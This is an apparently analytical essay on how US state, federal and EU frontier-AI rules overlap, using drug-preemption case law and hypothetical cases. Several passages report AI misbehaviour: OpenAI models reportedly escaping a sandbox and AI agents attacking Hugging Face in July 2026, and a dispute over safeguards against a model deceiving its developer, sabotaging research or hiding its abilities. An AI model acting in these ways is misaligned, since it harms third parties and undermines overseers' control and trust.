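# Duplicated and conflicting obligations when firm licences and model approvals overlap

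## Firm-level and model-level rules for frontier AI, and which exist today

Governments can regulate advanced artificial intelligence (AI) through firm-level rules, which are duties or licences that apply to a developer and cover all its models, or through model-level rules, which are duties, tests or permissions that apply to a single model or release. A model is the trained software behind a product such as ChatGPT or Claude. A developer subject to both kinds of rule, or to the same kind from several governments, may have to do the same work twice and may face demands that it cannot meet together. This problem was hypothetical a few years ago, when hardly any rules existed. As of December 2026, three US states, the US federal government and the European Union all have laws or agreements that apply to the same handful of companies.

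Banking and medicine illustrate the difference. A bank needs a licence before it may take deposits. The supervisor examines the bank's capital, managers and controls, and once licensed, the bank can usually launch a new savings account or mortgage without applying for another licence. If the supervisor revokes the licence, the whole business stops. A drug company needs approval for each product. It submits trial results for one drug and one use, and approval of that drug does not cover the next. If a drug is refused, the company's other drugs stay on sale. Governments also regulate both the company and the product in medicine. In the EU, a manufacturer needs an authorisation for its production as well as a marketing authorisation for each medicine.

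The main firm-level instrument in AI law is the safety framework, a developer's written account of how it assesses and limits severe risks across its models. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, requires large developers to write, publish and comply with such a framework. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), lists ten matters the framework must cover. They include the thresholds at which a model's capabilities become dangerous, the security of unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), the use of outside evaluators, and the response to critical safety incidents (events the developer must report, such as a harmful loss of control). The company largely chooses what to commit to under each heading. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes this as leaving risk management to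 the companies while giving government the means to check it.

An approval condition is a requirement that a government attaches to the release or use of a particular model. The government writes the terms, which may have no counterpart in the company's own framework. For example, a directive of 12 June 2026 barred non-US citizens from two Anthropic models. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a study from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the directive as an export control measure.

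Both kinds of rule apply mainly to frontier developers, meaning companies that train models above a legal threshold. The US state laws set this threshold at 10^26 computing operations, counting both the original training run and later fine-tuning. The heavier duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, those whose combined revenue with their affiliates exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

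### No formal licence in the United States or the EU

Neither the United States nor the European Union issues a formal licence to frontier developers. The closest equivalent is in New York, where section 1428 of the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* forbids a large frontier developer to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless it has a current disclosure statement on file and has paid its share of the regulator's costs. The statement that the Act describes consists of names, addresses, significant owners and three points of contact, and the section does not make filing depend on whether the developer's models are safe. Gluck, in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, calls it a "registration-style" programme, which seems right. Illinois has a nearly identical clause but requires renewal every year, rather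 than every two years as in New York.

The EU's AI Act does not require providers of general-purpose models to get permission before release. A provider whose model meets the Act's test for "systemic risk" must notify the European Commission within two weeks. The Commission can later require changes or order the model off the market.

US federal practice is harder to classify. An executive order of June 2026 set up a framework, which CSIS describes as voluntary, for companies to give the government access to their models before release. "The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System" (Lawfare, October 2026) notes that the order disclaims any licensing requirement but argues that a licensing system has emerged anyway. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* goes further, saying the administration is "regularly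 preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". That is an advocacy group's account, and "regularly" may be too strong. Still, the June directive shows that the federal government can stop a model without a licensing statute.

China is a partial exception. Article 17 of its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, requires a security assessment and a filing from providers whose public services could shape opinion or mobilise people. The procedure is officially called a filing, but in practice providers complete it before launching such a service, so it works much like an approval. Unlike the Western proposals for frontier licensing, it applies to a service offered to the public in mainland China, gives the company no general licence and does not depend on a computing threshold. Much of the assessment concerns the content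 the service may produce, whereas the US state laws deal with mass-casualty risks.

### The regimes as of December 2026

Overlap in the United States and the EU therefore arises between partial regimes, none of which was built as a complete licensing system.

| Regime | Attaches to | Run by | Binding? | In effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Company (framework) and each model (transparency report) | Office of Emergency Services; Attorney General | Yes | 1 January 2026 |
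| New York RAISE Act | Company (framework, registration) and each model (transparency report) | Office in the Department of Financial Services; Attorney General | Yes | From 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Company (framework, registration, audit) and each model (transparency report) | Emergency Management Agency; Attorney General | Yes | From 1 January 2027; some duties from 2028 |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose model duties | Each model, through its provider | European Commission's AI Office | Yes | 2 August 2025; fines possible a year later |
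| EU Code of Practice, safety chapter | Company (framework) and each model (report) | AI Office | Voluntary to sign | Published July 2025 |
| US executive order on pre-release access | Each model | Federal agencies | Voluntary | June 2026 |
| White House Accord | Company | White House | Voluntary | Signed 29 September 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Company, with a power over single models | Federal government | Proposal only | Not law |

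Of the three state laws, only California's already applies; Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) gives its start date. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* reports that the Illinois law takes effect on the same day as New York's. Some of the Illinois obligations, including an annual outside audit, start in 2028, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. The engrossed text, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, also delays the duty to have a framework until 2028, but it is an earlier version than the signed Act.

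The Accord is the newest federal item. Arnold & Porter (November 2026), in "What's In A Name? Executive Order Directs Agencies To Say 'Super Intelligence'...", describes it as a set of voluntary commitments signed with President Trump. Its terms cover how a company organises its safety work and do not make any release conditional on a test.

The FRONTIER Act was introduced on 23 July 2026 and referred to two House committees (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reported that a cosponsor wanted a committee session on the bill in September. As of 17 September, none of the 11 AI bills that had cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

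Most of these regimes combine firm-level and model-level rules. SB 53, usually called a framework law, imposes a firm-level duty to have a framework, but the same section also requires a transparency report for every new or substantially modified frontier model by the day of release. A large developer must summarise its risk assessments of the model in that report, and its framework must explain how it reviews those assessments when deciding whether to deploy. The EU's Code of Practice also combines the two. A signatory adopts one framework for the company and sends the AI Office a report on each covered model, generally by the time the model goes on the market. Signing the Code is optional, but a developer that doesn't sign must still meet its obligations under the AI Act.

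A property of a model can trigger a firm-level duty. Under SB 53, the framework belongs to the company, but a company becomes a frontier developer only by training, or starting to train, a model of the specified size. Coverage under the FRONTIER Act would instead depend on how much a company invests in AI research and development, as one of the bill's sponsors explains in the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) also describes a model-level rule in the bill, a federal power to restrict an individual model in an emergency.

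### Where the licensing proposals came from

Licensing was a mainstream proposal in 2023, and according to CSIS, OpenAI openly advocated it for powerful models. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) described two stages at which a government could require a licence. A deployment licence would let a developer release a new model widely once it had shown compliance with safety standards, which they compared to testing drugs before sale. A development licence would come earlier, because thieves can steal unreleased models and companies use them internally. To obtain it, a developer might have to secure its models against theft, keep a register of safety incidents and assess the risks before beginning a training run.

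The paper addresses whether the company or the model should hold the licence in one line of a footnote: at either stage, training or release, "one could license either the activity or the entity". This allows four designs. A government could license a company to train frontier models in general, approve each training run, license a company to release models, or approve each release. The paper's precedents include both kinds of rule. Banks hold licences as institutions, and US laboratories register as holders of dangerous pathogens, whereas an experimental aircraft needs its own certificate before it may fly.

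Anderljung and colleagues thought licensing was justified only for the highest-risk activities, where other approaches looked inadequate. They warned that applying it to 2023 models could impose a burden out of proportion to the risk.

The following year, California's legislature took up a milder proposal, SB 1047. It would have required developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to have safety plans and exercise reasonable care. A later amendment limited the bill to models that also cost at least $100 million to train. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. Much of the later case for firm-level regulation came from criticism of the bill's threshold.

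In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) point out that OpenAI released o1 and a much smaller version, o1-mini, around the time of the veto. The larger model owed much of its ability to reinforcement learning and to the compute it used while answering. The smaller one outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics, but would almost certainly have escaped SB 1047. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that training compute is hard to count. A legislature would have to decide whether to include failed runs, the compute used to generate synthetic training data, and the compute used to run a model that keeps learning after release. States might decide differently, so the same model could be a covered model in one state and not in another.

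Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead define coverage by the company, for instance by its annual spending on AI research and development. A company-wide regime could also cover activities that are not specific to any model, such as handling secret algorithms or monitoring for sabotage by insiders. A few months earlier, Ball (2025) had argued in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that developers update their models almost weekly and that continual learning may one day make it hard to identify "the model" as a single object, while the corporation is likely to remain a usable legal category. (Ball has since joined OpenAI, as Ziosi and colleagues note.) Both arguments leave room for model-level duties, which Ball and Ramakrishnan would place inside a regime that covers the developer's activities as a whole.

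Congress has both firm-level and model-level proposals before it. The FRONTIER Act's spending test is close to the one Ball and Ramakrishnan suggested. The bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, described in Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, would instead make developers submit their most powerful models to government testing before marketing them.

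### Why one developer falls under several regimes

The three state laws define whom they cover in almost the same words. New York and Illinois adopted California's computing threshold and revenue test, so a company that counts as a large frontier developer in one state will, for now, count as one in the others. The EU's AI Act covers more models. It presumes systemic risk from 10^25 operations, a tenth of the states' threshold, so any model that meets the states' computing threshold also meets the EU's. The Commission can also designate models below 10^25. These definitions may diverge, as the Center for Data Innovation warns, since the Commission can amend its thresholds and California must review its own every year.

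A developer can fall under several of these regimes at once, wherever it is based. The RAISE Act covers models developed, deployed or operated even partly in New York, which includes a chatbot on the open internet whose developer has no office in the state. Gluck observes that SB 53 is not explicitly limited to companies based in California. The EU's duties apply to models placed on the European market, regardless of the developer's location. Complying with one regime generally does not discharge the duties under another. Under both the New York and Illinois texts, the obligations are cumulative with those under other law, with narrow exceptions for incident reporting in New York and for certain federal standards in Illinois.

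The federal arrangements involve the same few companies. According to CSIS, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body, has pre-release evaluation agreements with Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. "Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor" (Reuters, December 2026) lists Anthropic, Google and OpenAI among the six companies working to the Accord's deadlines.

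If one of these three firms releases a new frontier model worldwide in February 2027, it will need a published framework and a transparency report that satisfy both California and New York, and current disclosure statements in New York and Illinois. For the EU, it must evaluate the model and document the results, and if it has signed the Code, it must also report on the model to the AI Office. The firm may also have given the model to federal testers before any of this becomes public.

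## What counts as duplication, divergence and conflict

A developer with filings due in California, New York, Illinois and Brussels has a lot of work to do, but it may still be able to meet all its obligations. To distinguish obligations that are burdensome from those that are impossible to meet together, consider two rules that apply to the same developer. Let A be the set of courses of action that the first rule permits, and B the set that the second permits. A course of action includes everything relevant to either rule, such as the tests the developer runs, the documents it files and when, and whether it releases the model.

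Two rules diverge if A and B differ but have at least one member in common. They conflict if they have none.

Some divergence is trivial because one rule is simply stricter than the other. If one regulator requires two weeks of outside testing before release and another requires four, a developer that tests for four weeks complies with both. Finding a way to comply with both takes more work when each rule forbids something the other allows. If one regulator accepts tests by the developer or a university, and another accepts tests by a university or a government laboratory, only a university's tests satisfy both.

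Three rules can conflict even when any two of them are compatible. Suppose three governments each require a developer to appoint one auditor for all purposes. The first accepts firm X or Y, the second Y or Z, and the third X or Z. The developer can satisfy any two of the governments but not all three.

Two rules duplicate each other when a developer owes the same act or evidence under both, and doing or providing it once does not discharge both duties. Comparing A and B shows whether a developer can satisfy both rules, but not how much repeated work that takes. Suppose two regulators each require the same test of whether a model helps people make biological weapons, and each accepts only a test that its own staff have watched. The developer can satisfy both rules in many ways, but all of them include running the test twice. If both regulators would accept one report, the only extra work is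 sending it to the second regulator. Two rules can also duplicate and diverge at once, for example if they require reports that share most of their headings and differ on a few.

### The Government Accountability Office's definitions

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, has its own vocabulary for overlapping government work. GAO's *Fragmentation, Overlap, and Duplication* (2015) defines three terms:

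- Fragmentation: more than one federal agency, or more than one part of an agency, works in the same broad area of national need, and there is room to improve the service.
- Overlap: several agencies or programmes have similar goals, use similar methods or serve similar beneficiaries.
- Duplication: two or more agencies or programmes do the same things, or provide the same services, for the same beneficiaries.

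GAO places fragmentation, overlap and duplication on a continuum because the first two can be early signs of duplication. It also accepts that having several agencies in one area is sometimes beneficial.

These definitions describe what agencies do, whereas the set test describes what a developer must do, so the same case can be classified differently under each. If two federal agencies ran the same tests on the same model, that would be duplication in GAO's sense, even if the developer gave them access once and did nothing more. An export control office and a consumer protection office may have different jobs and still demand the same evidence from a developer in two formats. GAO's terms also don't cover incompatible demands. A conflict need not be at the far end of GAO's continuum, because two agencies with little in common can still issue orders that a developer cannot obey together.

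### Whether a developer can always comply by not releasing

The definition of conflict has a problem under any approval regime, because it implies that no two rules about releasing models could ever conflict. Such rules apply only to a developer that releases a model, so a developer that keeps its model off the market breaks neither. Non-release therefore belongs to both A and B, and the two sets always overlap.

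The argument is sound for rules about a future release, but it does not cover every rule. Under California's SB 53, for example, the duty to have a safety framework does not depend on a release. The argument also does not apply to a developer that has already published a model's weights, since the developer cannot recall the copies. American courts faced the same argument in drug cases, because a drug company can always stop selling.

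Those cases concern preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law. The Regulatory Review's *EPA-Approved Pesticide Labels Reign Supreme* (2026) explains that preemption by definition rests on a conflict between the two. Congress sometimes specifies which state laws a statute displaces, but the Congressional Research Service's *Preemption of Drug and Medical Device Claims* notes that the federal drug statute does not do so for prescription drugs. The courts therefore had to ask whether a company could comply with both federal and state law.

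One test for conflict comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Florida Lime & Avocado Growers, Inc. v. Paul* (1963). California banned the sale of avocados with less than 8% oil, while the federal rules for Florida avocados judged maturity by picking date, size and weight. Florida growers sued to stop California from applying its rule to fruit that met the federal rules. The Court held that state law must give way where complying with both governments is "a physical impossibility". It gave the example of a federal rule against marketing avocados with more than 7% oil, alongside a state rule excluding those with less than 8%. The actual rules were compatible because the federal dates were only the earliest on which growers could pick, so growers could leave the fruit on the trees until it contained enough oil.

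The Court treated its 7% and 8% example as a clear case of impossibility, even though a grower could have obeyed both rules by staying out of California. It did not have to decide whether complying counts as possible when it ruins the product, because the one group of Florida avocados that reached 8% oil only when past its prime shipped too badly to be worth selling in California anyway. A developer could face that unanswered question if the only safeguard acceptable to two regulators made its model useless.

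Fifty years later, in *Mutual Pharmaceutical Co., Inc. v. Bartlett* (2013), the U.S. Supreme Court directly considered the option of not selling. Karen Bartlett had taken a generic version of the painkiller sulindac and suffered a skin reaction that left her disfigured and nearly blind. A jury awarded her more than $21 million under New Hampshire law. As the majority read that law, the manufacturer had to make the drug safer by changing its design or strengthening its warning. It could do neither, because federal law required the generic drug to match the brand-name drug in both respects. The appeals court had said that the company could choose not to make sulindac at all.

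The Supreme Court rejected this answer by five votes to four. The majority observed that in every case where the Court had found impossibility, the company could have avoided the conflict by ceasing to act. If that option counted, the doctrine would be "all but meaningless". Ballard Spahr's *Supreme Court Rejects ‘Stop-Selling’ Argument in Conflict Preemption Cases* interprets the holding as applying beyond drugs. However, the majority did not extend its reasoning to laws that directly prohibit a product's sale.

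The set test can follow the same approach by removing from A and B every course in which the developer does not release the model. If both sets still have members but share none, the rules conflict. If one set is left empty, its rule is a ban on release. A ban is only stricter than a rule that permits release, because the developer can obey both by not releasing the model. But a ban conflicts with a duty to supply the model, because the developer would break one of the rules whether or not it released the model.

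The two dissents in *Bartlett* raised questions that this approach leaves unsettled. Justice Breyer thought the company could literally comply with both federal and state law, by leaving the state or paying the damages. He added that forcing a product off the market might still defeat a federal purpose, but he saw no convincing evidence of that for sulindac. Justice Sotomayor objected that federal approval gives a company permission to sell a drug, but no right to sell it free of state liability. She argued that when one government permits what another restricts, the company can follow the stricter rule. The majority answered that federal law not only permitted sulindac's sale but also required a specific label that state law did not allow.

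The majority's approach is more useful for sorting rules into types, because almost nothing would count as a conflict on Breyer's view. But finding a conflict does not show which rule should give way. If a model is dangerous, keeping it off the market may be the right outcome. Breyer asks whether withdrawal would seriously damage the purpose of the federal scheme, and that question is a better guide to which rule should give way. The Constitution sets an order of priority only between federal and state law, so it does not rank one state's law above another's or US law above EU law.

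### Changing an approved product without permission

Bartlett's case depended on whether a company can change an approved product on its own authority. The Supreme Court had already considered that question in two cases about drug warnings, with opposite results.

In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the state claim. Diana Levine lost her forearm after a clinician injected the antinausea drug Phenergan directly into her vein and it reached an artery. A Vermont jury found the warning on the label inadequate. The manufacturer, Wyeth, argued that it could not strengthen a label approved by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). But an FDA regulation allowed the company to add or strengthen a warning as soon as it filed an application, without waiting for a decision, so it could have complied with both federal and state law.

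The FDA could still have rejected the new warning later, so the Court left Wyeth a defence if it had "clear evidence" that the agency would have refused. According to SCOTUSblog's *Merck Sharp & Dohme Corp. v. Albrecht*, the Court specified in 2019 that a manufacturer must show that it fully informed the FDA of the reasons for the warning and that the FDA then told the manufacturer it would not approve the change.

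Generic drug manufacturers won in the U.S. Supreme Court's *PLIVA, Inc. v. Mensing* (2011). Gladys Mensing and Julie Demahy developed a severe neurological disorder after taking generic metoclopramide, a digestive drug, for several years. State law required a stronger warning, but federal law required generic labels to match the brand-name label, and the FDA did not let generic manufacturers use the quick procedure available to Wyeth. They could only ask the FDA to work with the brand-name manufacturer on a new label for both drugs.

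The two women argued that the companies had not even asked. The Court called this "a fair argument" but rejected it, because the test was whether a company "could independently do under federal law what state law requires of it". A company cannot act independently if it needs special permission that depends on an agency's judgement. The Court reasoned that most conflicts would otherwise vanish, since one can often imagine an agency or Congress changing the rules. It acknowledged that the result would make little sense to the women, who could have sued if their pharmacists had given them the brand-name drug.

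The question returned in 2026, when Monsanto, the maker of the weedkiller Roundup, argued that it could not add a warning because the Environmental Protection Agency must first approve any change to a pesticide label (Mondaq, *Supreme Court Grapples with Roundup® Federal Preemption*). The Supreme Court ruled for Monsanto in June, by seven votes to two. *SCOTUS Rules FIFRA Preempts State Failure-to-Warn Claims for Roundup Cancer Warnings* (Hjelmaas, 2026) reports that the Court relied on an express preemption clause in the pesticide statute. The drug cases therefore remain the better guide where Congress has written no such clause.

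Suppose Congress required federal approval for frontier models without specifying what happens to state law, and each approval set the model's safeguards. A state then requires a stronger filter against requests about biological weapons. If the federal rules let the developer strengthen a safeguard as soon as it files a notice, it can obey both governments, as Wyeth could. If every change needs prior approval, the developer can't obey both on its own, like the generic drug manufacturers, and the state requirement would probably be preempted.

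The procedure would also affect what developers do. If developers could strengthen safeguards by notifying the federal agency, without waiting for approval, they could escape a state requirement only by trying the stronger safeguard or showing that the agency had refused it. If they needed permission, they could escape the requirement without asking for the change. Congress could avoid that result by requiring only notice for stronger safeguards, but such a provision would be harder to write for models than for drugs. A new warning leaves the drug unchanged, whereas retraining a model to refuse more requests changes what the agency tested and may alter the model's behaviour elsewhere. A filter that runs outside the model is closer to a label, so Congress could require only notice for outside filters and limits on use, but approval for retraining.

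Today's voluntary federal arrangements would give a developer little protection from state law. In *Wyeth*, the Court distinguished a regulation with the force of law, which can displace state requirements, from an agency's mere assertion that state law obstructs its work. An agreement to let federal testers examine a model does not by itself forbid anything a state requires. The June 2026 directive did restrict Anthropic's models, but it did not contradict a state law that merely allowed those models to be on the market. Anthropic could comply with both by following the directive.

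### Conflicts of timing and obstruction

In a conflict of timing, a developer can do what each rule requires, but not in the required order or by the deadlines. Timing is the only problem if the developer could comply with all the rules once the deadlines and the required order of steps were removed. The avocado growers would have faced such a conflict if the federal rules had set a latest picking date that fell before their fruit reached 8% oil.

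Many apparent timing conflicts disappear because the developer chooses when to release a model. If one regulator wants to examine a model for 30 days before release and another wants a report on the day of release, the developer can comply with both by waiting a month, though the delay may be expensive. The conflicts that remain usually involve an event the developer cannot postpone, such as the theft of model weights, because holding back the next model does not extend the deadlines that the event triggers.

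Obstruction occurs when a developer can comply with both rules, but complying with one defeats the purpose of the other. The test is whether each rule would still achieve its purpose if the developer fully complied with both. US courts treat obstruction as another ground for preemption. In *Florida Lime*, the Supreme Court asked whether California's rule was an "obstacle" to the "full purposes and objectives of Congress", and found that it was not. Obstruction needs its own category here because a developer could complete every item on its compliance list without noticing the problem.

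Obstruction is also easier to allege than to prove. Wyeth argued that state juries would upset the FDA's expert balance of a drug's risks and benefits. The Supreme Court disagreed, noting that Congress had known about such lawsuits for decades and had never displaced them for prescription drugs, though it had written a preemption clause for medical devices in 1976. The Court gave no deference to a 2006 FDA statement supporting Wyeth's view, because the agency had reversed its longstanding position without a reasoned explanation and had not invited public comment on the question. A claim that one AI rule obstructs another should likewise require evidence of purpose from the text of a law or a properly considered regulation.

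### Five hypothetical cases

The rules in these cases are invented.

| Rules | Type | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Two states require an annual audit of a developer's safety framework, covering the same questions. Each accepts only auditors on its own list, and no auditor is on both lists. | Duplication | The developer can comply, but only by paying for the same audit twice. |
| One law requires a developer to keep users' conversations for at least a year so that investigators can trace misuse. Another requires it to delete them within 30 days. | Conflict | Each law allows the model's release, but no storage period satisfies both. |
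| A federal approval allows a developer to sell access to a model to any US business. A state forbids sales to businesses whose identity the developer has not checked. | Divergence | The state rule is stricter. Checking every customer satisfies both. |
| After a theft of model weights, one authority requires a public notice within three days. Another forbids any notice for ten days while the police investigate. | Timing | Without the dates, the developer could wait for the police and then publish. |
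| A federal agency tests models with unpublished questions and gives the developer a copy, without requiring secrecy. A state requires developers to publish all the test materials they hold. | Obstruction | The developer can do both, but later models may train on the questions, which would spoil the test. |

The identity check counts as a stricter rule under the set test, because the state forbids some sales that the federal government has approved. It does not conflict with the approval, which does not require the developer to sell to anyone, and no federal rule prevents the developer from checking identities. There would be a conflict if the approval barred the developer from collecting identity documents. Even a state ban on all sales of the model would count only as a stricter rule under the test. A court might still strike down the ban, since the Supreme Court remarked in the avocado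 case that no state may completely exclude federally licensed commerce.

The conflict over stored conversations would disappear if the deletion law covered only personal data and investigators did not need that data. The developer could then remove identifying details within 30 days and keep the rest for a year. An exemption from either law would also resolve the conflict, but only once the developer had it. Under the reasoning in *Mensing*, the chance that a regulator will grant one does not make the two laws compatible.

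## When a company's safety framework and a model's approval conditions disagree

In the drug cases, governments wrote both of the rules that a company had to satisfy, but a large frontier developer in California writes one of its rules itself. California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, the central section of SB 53, requires it to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework. A developer that breaks its framework now risks a suit by the attorney general and a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. So if a government's condition for one model departs from the framework, obeying the condition may put the developer in breach of California law.

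Unlike the generic drug manufacturers, the developer can resolve a conflict by changing its framework without anyone's permission. The new text need not meet any set level of safety. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) notes that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for what developers disclose. After a material modification, the developer must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Under the set test, the courses of action that SB 53 permits include amending the framework and then following the new text. Most clashes between a condition and a framework are therefore divergences, though the developer may have to rewrite its framework to satisfy both rules.

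The 30-day period is a deadline for publishing a change and does not suspend the duty to comply with the framework. A developer that starts following a contrary condition on 1 May and amends its framework on 5 May has departed from that framework for four days, however quickly it publishes the amendment. The section does not specify which version binds a developer that has adopted a change but not yet published it. The new version probably does, since the deadline runs from the modification. A developer can avoid this uncertainty by publishing the change on the day it makes it.

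Developers do revise these commitments. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* cites a finding by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that rates AI companies, that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development near certain red lines. A company that can easily amend its framework can prevent conflicts with a model's approval conditions, but the framework is then a weaker commitment.

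The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would make frameworks harder to amend. The bill repeats the duty to comply with one's own framework and the 30-day deadline for a justification, and it adds a yearly third-party compliance audit. The Commerce Department would also set minimum requirements for frameworks. A developer could then no longer resolve every conflict by amending its framework, because an amendment that fell below the minimum would be unlawful.

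### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public dispute over the duty to comply was about what a company's framework required, not about a government condition. On 5 February 2026, five weeks after SB 53 took effect, OpenAI published its safety report on GPT-5.3-Codex, a model that writes software. It was the first model OpenAI had treated as "High" in cybersecurity under its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged within days that OpenAI had broken SB 53. The group said the framework required safeguards against a model deceiving the company, sabotaging its research or hiding its abilities, and that OpenAI had released the model without them.

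OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. In its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the company conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and could suggest that any internal deployment of a model rated High in cybersecurity needed these safeguards. It wrote that it had meant to require them only when that capability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It judged that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that autonomy.

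That reading has a rationale, since a model would probably need to sustain a plan for some time to copy itself out of the company or sabotage research. But the evidence for OpenAI's judgement was thin. The company acknowledged that it had no robust evaluations of long-range autonomy and had relied on proxies. It also reported that US government testers had seen the model make progress on difficult hacking tasks over tens of hours. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. If the critics read the framework correctly, OpenAI will have trouble showing that it complied. It was monitoring internal use only after the fact, and it concedes in the system card that this would not be adequate for the formal report on internal deployment safeguards.

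Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that sponsored SB 53, objected that OpenAI should have updated its framework before the release instead of calling it ambiguous afterwards. The legal issue is whether OpenAI explained the framework or changed it. If OpenAI explained what the framework already meant, it had no modification to publish or justify. If it changed the meaning, the old text bound it until the date of the change. Section 22757.12 contains no rule for ambiguous frameworks. Its exception for statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances applies only to the ban on false or misleading statements, not to the duty to comply.

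The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no public decision on the complaint appears to have followed. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) describes the state's November suit against OpenAI, which concerns a later event, the July attack by the company's AI agents on the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. The Attorney General of California's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and nuisance laws on its cover and alleges, among other things, that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies". If a court accepts that argument, a developer that breaks its own rules could face liability under these much older laws as well.

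Ambiguity in a framework would matter more if a government based an approval condition on it, for example by requiring a developer to "apply its safeguards for High models". The approving agency and California's attorney general could then interpret the same sentence differently, and the developer would have to satisfy both. Ziosi and colleagues treat the level of detail in frameworks as an open question for California. More detail would make such disputes less likely, but it would also make an approval condition more likely to contradict the framework.

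### Stricter conditions and excluded methods

If an approval condition is only stricter than the framework, the two diverge, but the framework doesn't need to be amended. For example, if a developer has committed to block requests for help with 50 listed pathogens and a condition on one model requires it to block requests for 80, blocking all 80 satisfies both.

The answer changes if the framework also guarantees something to users. When OpenAI restricted hacking-related uses of GPT-5.3-Codex, it launched a programme giving vetted security professionals wider access so that they could find and fix weaknesses. If a developer had written such a programme into its framework as a way of reducing risk, an approval condition that closed the programme would look stricter but would stop the developer from keeping its commitment. The developer would have to amend the framework before complying with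 the condition.

A condition can also be looser than the framework. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that Astra, a model then in development, had reached a critical threshold for cyberattacks. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the company paused some internal work on the model until stronger controls were in place. A month earlier Calvin had told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI's framework prescribes safeguards for critical capabilities "before development can continue". A government permit to use such a model would not have released OpenAI from that commitment. OpenAI could have complied with both by waiting, because the permit would have allowed the work without requiring it, but waiting would have breached an order to supply the model at once.

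Conditions are harder to handle when they require a method the framework rules out. According to KQED, OpenAI had switched off its models' safety filters in the evaluation that led to the Hugging Face attack, so that it could measure their hacking ability accurately. Another developer might respond by promising in its framework never to run a powerful model without its filters. A government might then require an unfiltered test before approving the model, because a thief who stole the weights could remove the filters anyway. The framework and the condition conflict as written, but the rules behind them only diverge, because the developer can add an exception for tests in an isolated government facility, run the test and publish the change within 30 days.

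The developer loses that option if a second rule dictates the framework's content. That could happen under the FRONTIER Act if the Commerce Department's minimum requirements banned unfiltered tests. It could also happen if the approving agency made compliance with the existing framework a condition of the same approval, in which case the agency would have contradicted itself and only it could correct the conflict.

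A developer's own commitments can also create a conflict. SB 53 requires the framework to describe how the company revisits and updates it. A company that promises there to give 60 days' notice before weakening any safeguard arguably must comply with that notice period. If a government then demands the unfiltered test within two weeks, its deadline conflicts with the notice period. The developer can avoid this by adding an emergency exception to the notice period before such a demand arrives.

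### One framework and two models

An approval condition that matched a developer's safety framework when it was set can contradict a later version of that framework. Suppose Congress has authorized a federal agency to approve frontier models, and the agency copies the developer's safeguards into each approval. Under version 1 of a developer's framework, trained staff read every conversation that its software flags as possible help with biological weapons. Version 2 gives this work to a separate AI model and, to protect privacy, forbids employees to read users' conversations. It also replaces the developer's test of biological knowledge with a newer one. The developer has two models, Alder and Birch.

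| Date in 2027 | Event | Position of Alder | Position of Birch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March | The agency approves Alder on condition that staff read flagged conversations and that the developer repeats the old biology test after each major update | Framework and condition agree | In development |
| 1 June | The developer adopts version 2 for all its models | The condition requires staff to read conversations; the framework forbids it | In development |
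| 15 June | The agency approves Birch with the safeguards in version 2 | Clash continues | Framework and condition agree |
| 1 July | Last day to publish version 2 and its justification | Clash continues | Framework and condition agree |
| 1 September | The developer releases a substantially modified Alder | The developer must run both biology tests | Framework and condition agree |

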